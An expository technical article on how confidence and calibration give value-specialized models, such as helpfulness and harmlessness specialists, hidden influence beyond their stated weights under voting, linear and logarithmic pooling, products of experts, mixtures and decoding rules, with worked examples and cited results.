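# Confidence as hidden voting power when combining value-specialized models

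## Stated weight, confidence and calibration

Developers often want an AI system to serve several values at once, such as being useful to the person asking and not helping anyone do harm. They can train one model on everything together, or they can build a separate component, called a *specialist*, for each value and combine the outputs. A specialist may be a language model tuned on examples of harmless conduct, a scorer that rates replies for helpfulness, or a model instructed to judge from a single moral standpoint. Specialists disagree, so the designer needs a rule for combining them. Most such rules use a *stated weight* for each specialist, a number that expresses how much the designer wants that value to count.

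*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a small example of how stated weights set a trade-off between values. The paper compares versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, trained with different weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. When asked for sexually explicit writing, the version with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright, while the version with 0.5 on each value declined to write explicit material but offered a romantic scene instead. These weights act during the training of a single model, whereas with separate specialists they act on the outputs, but in both cases the designer chooses the trade-off by setting the weights.

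Under many combination rules, a specialist's influence also depends on its *confidence*, which is how concentrated its output is on one option. A more confident specialist can gain influence beyond its weight, even if no one intended this.

### One disagreement, three rules

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The user could be a worried parent or a poisoner, and the chatbot can either answer or refuse. A helpfulness specialist with stated weight 0.7 gives "answer" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. A harmlessness specialist with stated weight 0.3 gives "answer" 0.05 and "refuse" 0.95.

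The simplest rule is a weighted vote, in which each specialist's whole weight goes to its top option. "Answer" wins by 0.7 to 0.3.

A *linear pool* takes the weighted average of the probabilities. "Answer" gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, so the system refuses. A *logarithmic pool* raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one. The product is 0.6^0.7 × 0.05^0.3, or about 0.285, for "answer" and 0.4^0.7 × 0.95^0.3, or about 0.519, for "refuse". After rescaling, "answer" has about 0.35, so the system refuses again.

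If the harmlessness specialist gives "refuse" 0.6 instead of 0.95, both pools return to "answer", each at 0.54, even though the specialist's top option and both weights are unchanged.

| Rule | Harmlessness specialist at 0.95 for "refuse" | At 0.6 for "refuse" | Confidence at which the result flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | answer (0.7 to 0.3) | answer (0.7 to 0.3) | never |
| Linear pool | refuse ("answer" has 0.435) | answer (0.54) | about 0.73 |
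| Logarithmic pool | refuse ("answer" has about 0.35) | answer (0.54) | about 0.72 |

For any number of specialists, with weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to one, and any option k, the linear pool is

P(k) = w₁ p₁(k) + w₂ p₂(k) + … + wₙ pₙ(k)

and the logarithmic pool is

P(k) = p₁(k)^w₁ × p₂(k)^w₂ × … × pₙ(k)^wₙ ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the products over all the options.

With only two options, the linear pool selects the side with the larger product of weight and confidence, measured as the probability's distance from one half. Here the products are 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 for helpfulness and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for harmlessness. The logarithmic pool makes the same comparison using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. This gives 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.28 for helpfulness and 0.3 × 2.94 = 0.88 for harmlessness. Equal weights cancel in both comparisons, so the more confident specialist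 determines the decision. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that two equally weighted sources always produce the same yes-or-no decision under either pool, however far apart the pooled probabilities are.

The linear and logarithmic pools diverge when a specialist is nearly certain, because a probability can be at most 0.5 away from one half, while log-odds have no limit. If the helpfulness specialist had given "answer" 0.8, the harmlessness specialist could not have overturned it in the linear pool at any level of confidence, but could have in the logarithmic pool by giving "refuse" more than about 0.96. With the original numbers, raising the harmlessness specialist's probability for "refuse" from 0.95 to 0.999 lowers the pooled probability of "answer" only from 0.435 to 0.420 in the linear pool, but from 0.35 to 0.14 in the logarithmic pool.

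Whether that sensitivity helps depends on the case. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example where a monster hides under one of three beds and the experts nearly rule out different beds. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%, which is surely the better inference. But the same property lets any member with a non-zero weight reduce an option to zero in the logarithmic pool, which no member can do in the linear one, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes when applying both pools to hypothetical sub-agents inside a network. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, call linear pooling "highly democratic" and the product "pessimistic (and even dictatorial)".

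A specialist can dominate well short of certainty. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, consider three experts who estimate an unknown proportion at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first expert's distribution is far more concentrated than the other two, and the pooled distributions lean towards it. Equal weights in their formula give a pooled estimate of about 0.14, where a plain average of the three would be 0.5. (For bell-shaped predictions the quantity that does this work is the *precision*, one divided by the variance.)

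Statisticians developed these rules to combine opinions about a matter of fact, and gave the weights meanings suited to that task. Tammet and colleagues show that a weighted average is exactly right when each weight is the probability that its source is the one that applies, as when a question about "Cambridge" might concern either of two cities. For Carvalho and colleagues, a weight reflects how reliable an expert is. A weight that represents how much harmlessness matters fits neither meaning, so a designer who puts it into a pool is using the formula for something it wasn't developed to do. The formula may still work, but the derivations don't guarantee it.

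### Temperature and calibration

How confident a model looks depends partly on a setting that anyone can change. A classifier or language model first computes a raw score z(k) for each option, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. *Temperature*, written τ, divides the scores before that step:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j)/τ) over all options j

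A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. With two options, the log-odds are divided by the temperature, so lowering the harmlessness specialist's confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 requires a temperature of about 7.3.

Dividing all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so temperature never changes the model's own top option. But *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that when a system averages the probabilities of several models, rescaling their temperatures can change the group's choice without changing any member's. The cleaning-products example has this structure. A developer who tested the two versions of the harmlessness specialist separately, counting only how often the top option was right, would find no difference between them.

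Is 0.95 too confident? That depends on how often the model is right when it gives 0.95. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the predictions made with it turn out correct, and a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

probability(correct, given confidence c) = c

at every level c that it produces. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

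ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.65 and it gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, all of it due to overconfidence.

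Real models can do much worse. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied models after post-training, the stage at which developers tune a general text predictor to follow instructions and human preferences. These models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the calibration error was 20.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 50.4 points for Gemma3-4B. Prompting a model to state its confidence did not solve the problem, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct it raised the error from 37.2 points to 52.9. Fitting a single temperature to each model, using its base model as a guide and no answer key, reduced the average error over twelve models to about 5 points. These are open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But many specialists are produced by this kind of tuning, which seems to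 leave different models overconfident by quite different amounts.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a predictor that gives every case the same overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, though it cannot tell one case from another. Combining calibrated forecasts can also lose calibration. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) strengthens earlier proofs that a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, roughly because averaging spreads the forecasts out. Calibration is also defined only where there are correct answers to compare against. MedMCQA has these, but whether "refuse" was the right reply about the cleaners is partly what the weights are meant to settle.

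### Weight and temperature in the logarithmic pool

In the logarithmic pool, dividing a model's scores by a temperature τ is exactly equivalent to dividing its weight w by τ. The division raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them. The pool then raises the result to the power w, so each original probability enters the combined output with exponent w/τ. The rescaling constants are the same for every option and are absorbed into Z.

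Halving a specialist's temperature therefore has exactly the same effect on the pool as doubling its exponent, on every prompt and for any number of options. For example, halving the harmlessness specialist's temperature raises its confidence from 0.95 to about 0.997, and the pool then gives "answer" a probability of 0.185. Keeping the original temperature and raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 produces the same probability.

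If a designer sets weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the harmlessness specialist comes out of training with scores twice as large, the effective exponents are 0.7 and 0.6. Dividing both by 1.3 so that they sum to one flattens the pooled probabilities without changing which option comes first, so the designer is choosing between options as if the weights were 0.54 and 0.46. Conversely, lowering that specialist's confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 has the same effect as leaving it at 0.95 and cutting its exponent from 0.3 to about 0.04.

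Someone with the raw scores and the pooled output could recover only the ratio w/τ, not the weight w and temperature τ separately. For example, a weight of 0.3 at temperature ½ produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0.6 at temperature 1. Temperature 1 is just the scale on which training happened to leave the scores, so it isn't a neutral baseline for determining the "true" weight.

Tammet and colleagues applied the identity in a simulation with two sources, one reporting twice the log-odds that its evidence justified and the other reporting half. Exponents of ½ and 2 recovered the correct probabilities exactly and scored 0.380 bits per round on a logarithmic scoring rule, while the best pair of equal exponents scored 0.280. The exponents in this simulation only corrected the sources' confidence. If the sources had also represented values of different importance, the same two exponents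 would have had to reflect that importance too.

The linear pool has no such fixed equivalence between temperature and weight. Halving the harmlessness specialist's temperature lowers the probability of "answer" only from 0.435 to 0.421, because the specialist was already almost fully confident. Doubling its weight instead, and rescaling both weights to sum to one, lowers the probability to 0.346. On a given prompt, some change in weight will usually have the same effect as a change in temperature, but the change needed varies from prompt to prompt.

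### Stated weight and realised influence

*Realised influence* is how much the combined output changes when a specialist's output changes. Voting researchers have long known that influence can differ from weight. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the point to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that large states voting as blocs would have power out of proportion to their size. The paper adds that Martin was right that power need not be proportional to weight, although it would have been almost exactly proportional in the case he feared. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random.

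By that measure, the harmlessness specialist has no power in the weighted vote. It is on the winning side only when the helpfulness specialist agrees, which is half the time. A rule that ignores confidence does not produce 0.3 either.

Suppose the stated weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Over many prompts, the helpfulness specialist gives "answer" either 0.4 or 0.6, while the harmlessness specialist gives it either 0.05 or 0.95. In the linear pool, the helpfulness specialist can move the total by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the harmlessness specialist by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the harmlessness specialist's top option wins whenever the two differ. The logarithmic pool gives the same decisions, but the vote, with the same weights, settles every disagreement in favour of helpfulness.

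Builders of league tables and development indices face the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a university dean who scores staff by giving publications, teaching and administration a weight of one third each. If the three scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the final index and the other two for about 11% each. Putting the scores on a common scale removes this distortion but not the one caused by correlation. If the variances are equal and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two is nearly three times as important as publications by the same measure. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes the result as "unknown implicit weights" that arise from the correlations among the parts.

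In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate that fixes how many points on one score make up for a point lost on the other, as Paruolo and colleagues acknowledge. But this helps only someone who knows what a point is worth on each scale, and for a specialist's probabilities that depends on temperature.

The gap matters to a designer because the stated weight is the record of the value judgement. Paruolo and colleagues mention a common procedure in which experts divide 100 tokens among the components of an index, giving more to the more important ones. Readers of the index naturally take the resulting weights as priorities, and a colleague, auditor or regulator would naturally read an AI developer's 0.7 and 0.3 the same way. If a team then retrains the harmlessness specialist and its scores come out sharper, the system will refuse more often, although nobody decided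 that it should and the documentation still lists 0.7 and 0.3.

It may also be impossible to adjust the weights so that each component has its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. They found that in most instances, because of correlations among the components, no set of non-negative weights summing to one would have given each component the importance the index's developers had declared.

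## Image and text encoders combined by multiplication or averaging

The clearest account of confidence distorting a combination comes from work on images and captions. This work combined *encoders* rather than value-specialized models, and the researchers attributed the distortion to miscalibrated precision.

An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the photograph from the code. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder gives a bell-shaped distribution for each number in the code, with a mean and a precision, instead of a single value. A *multimodal* autoencoder uses one shared code for several kinds of input, such as a photograph and its caption, so it can generate a picture of the bird from the caption alone.

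The shared code needs a single distribution, but the photograph and the caption each suggest their own. One encoder that reads both inputs together is no use when the caption is missing, and a separate encoder for every possible subset of inputs soon becomes impractical. Wu and Goodman (2018), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, treated a photograph of a face and 18 attributes of it as 19 separate inputs, which would have required over half a million encoders. They trained one encoder per input and multiplied the distributions. If the inputs are independent of each other once the code is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

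p(z | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(z | x₁) × … × p(z | xₙ) ÷ p(z)ⁿ⁻¹

where z is the code, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and p(z) is the prior, the distribution of codes before any input arrives. The division removes the extra copies of the prior. (In the version that worked best, the prior simply joins the product as one more member.) When an input is missing, its encoder drops out of the product.

So multiplication has a proper derivation here, which it lacks for values. The derivation does assume that each encoder's precision is right.

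### Weight times precision

Wu and Goodman's product has no stated weights. Adding them gives the logarithmic pool, and for bell-shaped distributions one can work out exactly what each weight does. Take a single number z in the code, and let expert i (the usual name for a component in this literature) have mean μᵢ, precision Tᵢ and stated weight wᵢ. Its distribution is proportional to exp(−½ Tᵢ (z − μᵢ)²). Raising this to the power wᵢ multiplies the exponent by wᵢ, and multiplying the experts together adds their exponents:

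log P(z) = −½ [w₁T₁ (z − μ₁)² + … + wₙTₙ (z − μₙ)²] + constant

A sum of quadratics is a quadratic, so the result is another bell curve. It peaks where the slope is zero, that is, where the terms wᵢTᵢ (z − μᵢ) sum to zero. This gives

combined mean = (w₁T₁μ₁ + … + wₙTₙμₙ) ÷ (w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ)

and the combined precision is the denominator, w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ.

The combined mean is therefore an average of the experts' means, each weighted by the expert's stated weight times its precision. Suppose one expert has mean 0, precision 1 and stated weight 0.8, and another has mean 10, precision 9 and stated weight 0.2. The products are 0.8 and 1.8, so the combined mean is 18 ÷ 2.6, or about 6.9. Moving the second expert's mean by one unit moves the combined mean by about 0.69, so that expert has about 69% of the influence despite having only 20% of the stated weight. To limit its influence to 20%, the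 designer would have to give it a weight of about 0.027, assuming the two weights still sum to 1.

The combined precision also doesn't reflect disagreement between the experts. It is 2.6 whether they agree perfectly or lie ten units apart, because the means don't appear in the formula. In the example, the product settles on a value nearly seven standard deviations from the first expert's mean and more than nine from the second's. Both experts assign almost no probability to values that far from their means, but the output doesn't indicate a conflict.

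### The veto

The method goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), which models complicated data, such as images of faces, by combining many simple models, called experts. A weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a *mixture*, is always vaguer than its parts. A product can be much sharper, because each expert can enforce a different constraint. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert might give low probability to sentences whose tenses don't agree, and another to sentences whose subject and verb don't agree in number. A sentence that breaks either rule then gets a low probability from the product, even if it satisfies the other.

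This veto is both the method's attraction and its danger. In the lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, Hinton (2013) warns that the veto makes it "important not to have overconfident experts in a product model". Vague experts don't cause this problem, and many of them together can still make a sharp product.

In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) preferred to train the experts together, so that training could correct an expert that was too sharp for the group. He also considered training each expert separately and using the results as the starting point for a product. This requires raising their distributions to fractional powers, and in simulations the product was far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Value specialists that developers train one at a time are also trained separately, usually with no joint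 training afterwards.

### Weights that depend on the input

Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, tried to fix the product of experts for models trained separately. Their experts were Gaussian processes, which predict a number with a bell-shaped uncertainty around it. They observed that precision, the inverse of variance, would be the right weight if it were always correct. But a slightly wrong model can produce an inaccurate mean with too small a variance, and one such expert is enough to spoil the combined prediction.

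Their remedy was to give each expert an exponent that changes with the input. The exponent equals the drop in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) from the expert's state before seeing any data to its prediction at that input. An expert whose training data contain no information about an input gets an exponent of zero there, so it doesn't affect the combined prediction.

Cao and Fleet trained 512 experts of 256 data points each on three datasets, one of them UK apartment prices, and built the experts in three ways. On a score that punishes confident errors, where lower is better, the plain product scored between 205 and 3,622, and the weighted product scored below zero every time. Part of the gap arises because they scaled the weighted product's exponents to sum to one, whereas the plain product gives all 512 experts an exponent of one and adds up their precisions, so it would be badly overconfident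 even with decent experts. Squared error is a fairer test because it depends only on the combined mean, which a common scaling of the exponents doesn't change. With experts built from random subsets of the data, the weighted product cut the standardised squared error from 0.438 to 0.060 on SARCOS, a robotics dataset, but only from 0.00218 to 0.00214 on the apartment prices.

A deeper limit is that the drop in entropy comes from the expert's own variance, so a sharper expert gets a larger exponent in addition to its larger precision. If the two experts in the example above both started from a precision of 0.5, the rule would give them exponents of about 0.19 and 0.81, and the sharper expert's influence would be 97%, against 90% with equal exponents. The rule removes the influence of an expert whose variance correctly reflects a lack of information, but it doesn't correct for one whose variance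 is too low. Cao and Fleet concede that a large drop in entropy doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction, although it worked well in their experiments.

### Handwritten digits and house numbers

Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) made the same complaint about multimodal autoencoders in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*. They point out that training is likely to leave the encoders' precisions miscalibrated, because some kinds of input are more complex than others or because of how the networks were initialised, neither of which has anything to do with how much an input ought to count.

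Shi and colleagues paired handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) showing the same digit, and compared Wu and Goodman's product with a mixture that gave each encoder a weight of one half. They trained a simple classifier to read the digit from the code, and also checked whether the pictures each model generated showed matching digits. Chance is about 10%.

| Test | Product | Mixture |
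|---|---|---|
| Digit read from the code, given only the handwriting | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Digit read from the code, given only the house number | 9.1% | 68.0% |
| House number generated from handwriting shows the same digit | 9.5% | 86.4% |
| Handwriting generated from a house number shows the same digit | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| Handwriting and house number generated together match | 12.7% | 42.1% |

The handwriting had dominated. With photographs of birds and their captions, the image dominated instead. Jointly generated image-caption pairs had a correlation of −0.095 under the product and 0.263 under the mixture, compared with 0.273 for real pairs.

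The 9.1% must reflect what the house-number encoder failed to learn, because when the product model receives only a house number, the handwriting encoder is absent and its precision can't outweigh anything. The handwriting encoder probably supplied the digit during training, so training did little to make the house-number encoder learn it. Wu and Goodman knew of a related weakness. Many different sets of bell curves have the same product, so training on complete examples alone doesn't teach each encoder to work by itself, and they added partial examples to compensate. Specialists trained separately avoid this problem, but multiplying their outputs still weights each one's mean by its precision.

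The two models also differed in more than the pooling rule. Shi and colleagues' mixture used a different training objective and fixed the total spread of each encoder's distribution, which alone prevents any encoder from becoming sharper overall than the others. However, they also put a mixture into Wu and Goodman's code, changing as little else as possible. This version produced recognisable handwritten digits from house numbers, which the product could not, though neither version was good at generating matching pairs from scratch. This is decent evidence that the pooling rule matters, though it is less dramatic than the results in the table.

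### Between a product and a mixture

Vo and Valera (2026), in *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, propose a rule halfway between the two. It averages the square roots of the experts' densities, squares the result and rescales it:

P(z) ∝ (w₁√p₁(z) + … + wₙ√pₙ(z))²

Expanding the square gives each expert's density times its squared weight, plus a cross term 2wᵢwⱼ√(pᵢ(z)pⱼ(z)) for every pair. A cross term is large only where both experts assign some probability, so the rule gives higher density where experts agree. Vo and Valera then replace the result with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, and call this Hellinger aggregation.

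They illustrate it with two experts that roughly agree, at horizontal positions 0 and 1 with variances of 0.5 and 0.6, and a third, sharper one at 4 with a variance of 0.2. With equal weights, the mean is 2.5 for the product, about 1.7 for the mixture and about 1.3 for Hellinger aggregation. They also ran a simulation in which the good experts were centred on the truth, with a variance of 0.5, and two bad ones were centred elsewhere, with a variance of 0.2. The product followed the bad experts. By the precision formula, its mean is closer to the good experts than to the two bad ones only if there are more than five good experts.

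On real data, Vo and Valera measured *coherence*, roughly how often a generated picture matched its input. They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images.

| Rule | Birds: coherence | Birds: FID | Faces: coherence | Faces: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.233 | 148.7 | 0.315 | 75.6 |
| Mixture | 0.688 | 225.8 | 0.370 | 95.1 |
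| Hellinger | 0.750 | 157.6 | 0.386 | 80.2 |

The product makes the best-looking images, but they match the request least. Hellinger aggregation gets most of that image quality without matching the request so poorly. On the birds, its lead over the mixture in coherence is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the difference in image quality is larger than that variation.

When experts lie far apart, the cross terms vanish and the rule gives a mixture with *squared* weights, which distorts any unequal weights a designer sets. These benchmarks couldn't reveal the problem because all their weights were equal. In the example with means of 0 and 10, the combined mean is 0.04 × 10 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.6. The sharp expert's influence is 6%, compared with 69% under the product and the 20% the designer intended. The distortion now comes from the squaring rather than from precision.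 A designer could correct for it by entering the square roots of the intended weights, but only if the experts don't overlap. If they do, the cross terms make the result depend on precision again.

Vo and Valera report that when the weights were learned during training on the birds and the faces, the weights of the noisier inputs fell until a few inputs dominated, and both coherence and image quality got worse.

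Another response is to stop pooling. Sutter, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unity by Diversity* that forcing all inputs into one combined distribution is too restrictive. Their model keeps a separate code for each input and uses a mixture only to pull the codes towards one another during training. On three benchmarks, it balanced faithful reconstruction and useful codes better than the pooled models did. Separate codes suit a model that has to rebuild both a photograph and a caption, but a chatbot with a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist has to send one reply, so it must combine the specialists at some point.

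### Whether a mixture takes a vote

In the cleaning-products example, the harmlessness specialist determined the linear pool's choice through its high confidence. A mixture is a linear pool, so Shi and colleagues' claim that a mixture does not suffer from overconfident experts because it "effectively takes a vote" does not hold in general. If it did, combining value specialists in a mixture would be a simple way to fix the problem of overconfidence.

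Both observations are correct, and the difference lies in what happens after the pooling. Hinton describes a mixture as picking one of the models at random, according to the weights, and then letting that model generate the item. The chance of getting any option this way is its probability in the linear pool. So a system that *samples* from the pool, choosing each option with its pooled probability, behaves exactly as if each expert had sole control with a probability equal to its stated weight. An expert's confidence affects only what it does once it has control, not its chance of getting control.

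A system that picks the most probable option does not have this property. In the cleaning-products case, lowering the harmlessness specialist's confidence in "refuse" from 0.95 to 0.6 lowers the pooled probability of "refuse" from 0.565 to 0.46. A system that samples would then refuse about 10 percentage points less often, while one that picks the most probable option would go from always refusing to never refusing.

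The same holds for bell curves. The height of a curve's peak is proportional to the square root of its precision, so narrower curves have higher peaks. For a single number, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and well-separated means, the first expert has the mixture's highest peak until the second is more than 16 times as precise. For a code of 20 numbers, the length Shi and colleagues used for the digits, the heights multiply across dimensions, and the expert with a weight of 0.2 has the highest peak once it is about 15% more precise on each number.

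In their appendix, Shi and colleagues compare two training objectives for the same mixture. Their main objective drew equally many samples from each encoder and gave them equal weight. The other, which was mathematically tighter, weighted each sample in proportion to how well it accounted for the data relative to its probability under the encoders. With the tighter objective, the mixture drifted towards a single expert. When the model generated handwriting from a house number, the share with the right digit fell from 69.1% to 15.6%, and the share of pairs generated from scratch that matched fell from 42.1% to 24.2%. The formula for the mixture was the same in both cases, so the equal sampling must have kept one expert from dominating.

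Sampling has a drawback too, because it matches the stated weights over many prompts but not on each one. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different treatment. If the system has a 0.435 probability of answering the question about poisonous gas, a poisoner who asks three times has an 82% chance of getting at least one answer. A designer may well prefer the same decision every time, and would then have to deal with confidence some other way.

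### Mixtures of whole replies

With text, confidence can also shift the weights while the reply is being written. In Hinton's account the item that a mixture generates can be a whole sequence, so a mixture of language models picks one model and that model writes the entire reply. (Averaging the models afresh at every word with fixed weights is a different rule.) Software that produces the mixture's reply word by word needs the probability of the next word given the words so far. Dividing the mixture's probability for the longer text by its probability for the shorter one gives

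P(next word) = v₁p₁(next word) + … + vₙpₙ(next word), with vᵢ = wᵢLᵢ ÷ (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ)

where Lᵢ is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that model i gave to the words so far. The current weight vᵢ is the stated weight updated by Bayes' rule, and it answers the question of which model is probably writing this text.

The weights update quickly. Suppose two models have equal stated weights, and the first gave each of the first five words a probability of 0.9 while the second gave each 0.5. The likelihoods are 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and 0.5⁵, about 0.03, so the weights are now roughly 95 to 5. If the first model had started with a weight of only 0.2, its weight would now be 0.83.

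If the words are *sampled* from the mixture, the apparent takeover by the more confident model averages out. Let v be a model's current weight, p(y) its probability for the next word y, and P(y) the mixture's probability for y. After word y, the model's weight becomes v × p(y) ÷ P(y). Since word y comes up with probability P(y), the expected new weight is the sum over all words of P(y) × v × p(y) ÷ P(y). The P(y) cancels and the p(y) sum to one, which leaves v. The same argument applies at each step, so the expected weight stays at the stated weight for the whole reply.

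In the example, suppose the confident model gives its favourite word a probability of 0.9 at each step and the other model gives that word 0.5. Sampling produces the favourite five times in a row in about 31% of replies, and in those the confident model has 95% of the weight by the end. The other 69% of replies include at least one word to which the confident model gave a low probability, and its weight in those averages about 30%. Its average weight across all replies is still 50%.

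*Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next word, keeps only the first group. The favourite has a pooled probability of 0.7 at the first step, so greedy decoding takes it. The confident model's weight then rises to 0.64, which makes the favourite more probable at the next step. Greedy decoding never picks the unlikely words that would pull the weight back down, so the weights after five words are always 95 to 5.

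*Beam search*, which keeps several partial replies and returns the most probable complete one it finds, also favours confident models. Suppose a helpfulness specialist with a weight of 0.8 spreads its probability evenly over a thousand wordings of a good answer, and a harmlessness specialist with a weight of 0.2 always gives the same stock refusal. Each wording of the answer has a probability of 0.0008 in the mixture, and the refusal has 0.2. Sampling would answer the user 80% of the time, but a search for the most probable reply returns the refusal, only because the helpfulness specialist's probability is divided among many good answers.

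Sampling at a temperature below 1 falls in between, and even a moderately low temperature removes most of the protection. In this example, applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole replies would raise the share of refusals from 20% to 98%.

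## A standard and a robust classifier combined after calibration

Letting the more confident model decide is sometimes the right policy. The best case for it comes from *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which combined pairs of classifiers with opposite strengths.

A *standard* classifier, trained in the usual way, picks up any pattern that helps on its training data, including patterns that hold only there. In Living-17, one of the paper's datasets, the task is to identify the type of animal in a photograph. The bears in the training photographs are black bears and sloth bears, so a standard classifier may learn to recognize bears by the sloth bear's shaggy mane. That doesn't help when the test photographs show brown bears and polar bears. A *robust* classifier is trained in a way that discourages such shortcuts,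 for example by adjusting only the network's last layer. It usually does better on shifted data, such as the new bears, but often does worse on data from the same source as the training set.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of the standard and robust classifiers without using any shifted data. For each classifier, they used labelled familiar examples to find the temperature at which its average confidence equalled its accuracy. They then averaged the two sets of probabilities in a linear pool with equal weights, so when the classifiers disagree, the combined prediction depends on how confident each one is.

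### Why the more confident model should win

Suppose a standard model and a robust model, both calibrated, classify satellite images as cropland or not, and half of all images show cropland. For one image, the standard model gives "cropland" a probability of 0.9, and the robust model gives "not cropland" a probability of 0.7.

Of the images to which the standard model gives 0.9, nine in ten are cropland. Since cropland and other land are equally common overall, this output is nine times as likely for cropland as for other land. By the same reasoning, the robust model's output is 7/3 times as likely for other land as for cropland. If the two models' errors are independent given the true label, the ratios multiply to give odds of 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, in favour of cropland. The more confident model is then right in about 79% of such cases.

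For any number of labels, the calculation multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and divides the product by how common the label is, as Wu and Goodman did for encoders. When all labels are equally common, the division makes no difference, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two outputs makes fewer errors. Their proof therefore supports multiplying the probabilities, but their method averages them. The two rules can lead to different decisions when there are more than two labels, but on the seven datasets for which they trained several copies of each model, the calibrated versions of the rules had average accuracies of 78.4% and 78.6% on shifted data.

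The argument depends on calibration. If the standard model were right only 60% of the time when it gave 0.9, the true odds would be 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.64 to 1, and choosing its answer would be right in only 39% of cases. But if both models overstate the log-odds by the same factor, the larger one is still larger and the decision doesn't change. The temperatures therefore have to put the two models on a common scale. In a logarithmic pool, only the ratio of weight to temperature matters, so fitting the temperatures amounts to choosing the weights.

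### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on fourteen shifts. Eleven were natural, such as shifts to new places, to new subtypes or from drawings to photographs. In the other three, researchers had deliberately reversed a misleading cue. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the natural shifts and for the averages. Entity-30 covers broad categories such as food and motor vehicles, Landcover moves from the rest of the world to Africa, and Cropland moves between American states.

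| Data | Familiar: standard | Familiar: robust | Familiar: combined | Shifted: standard | Shifted: robust | Shifted: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Landcover | 76.9 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropland | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Average, natural shifts | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
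| Average, all shifts | 88.6 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 74.7 |

The paper also tested leaving out the calibration and tuning the weights instead. The tuned version used whichever weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gave the highest accuracy on familiar data. Adding raw scores is the same as multiplying probabilities.

| Method | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, probabilities averaged | 90.0 | 74.7 |
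| Uncalibrated, probabilities averaged | 89.4 | 73.1 |
| Uncalibrated, raw scores added | 89.5 | 72.8 |
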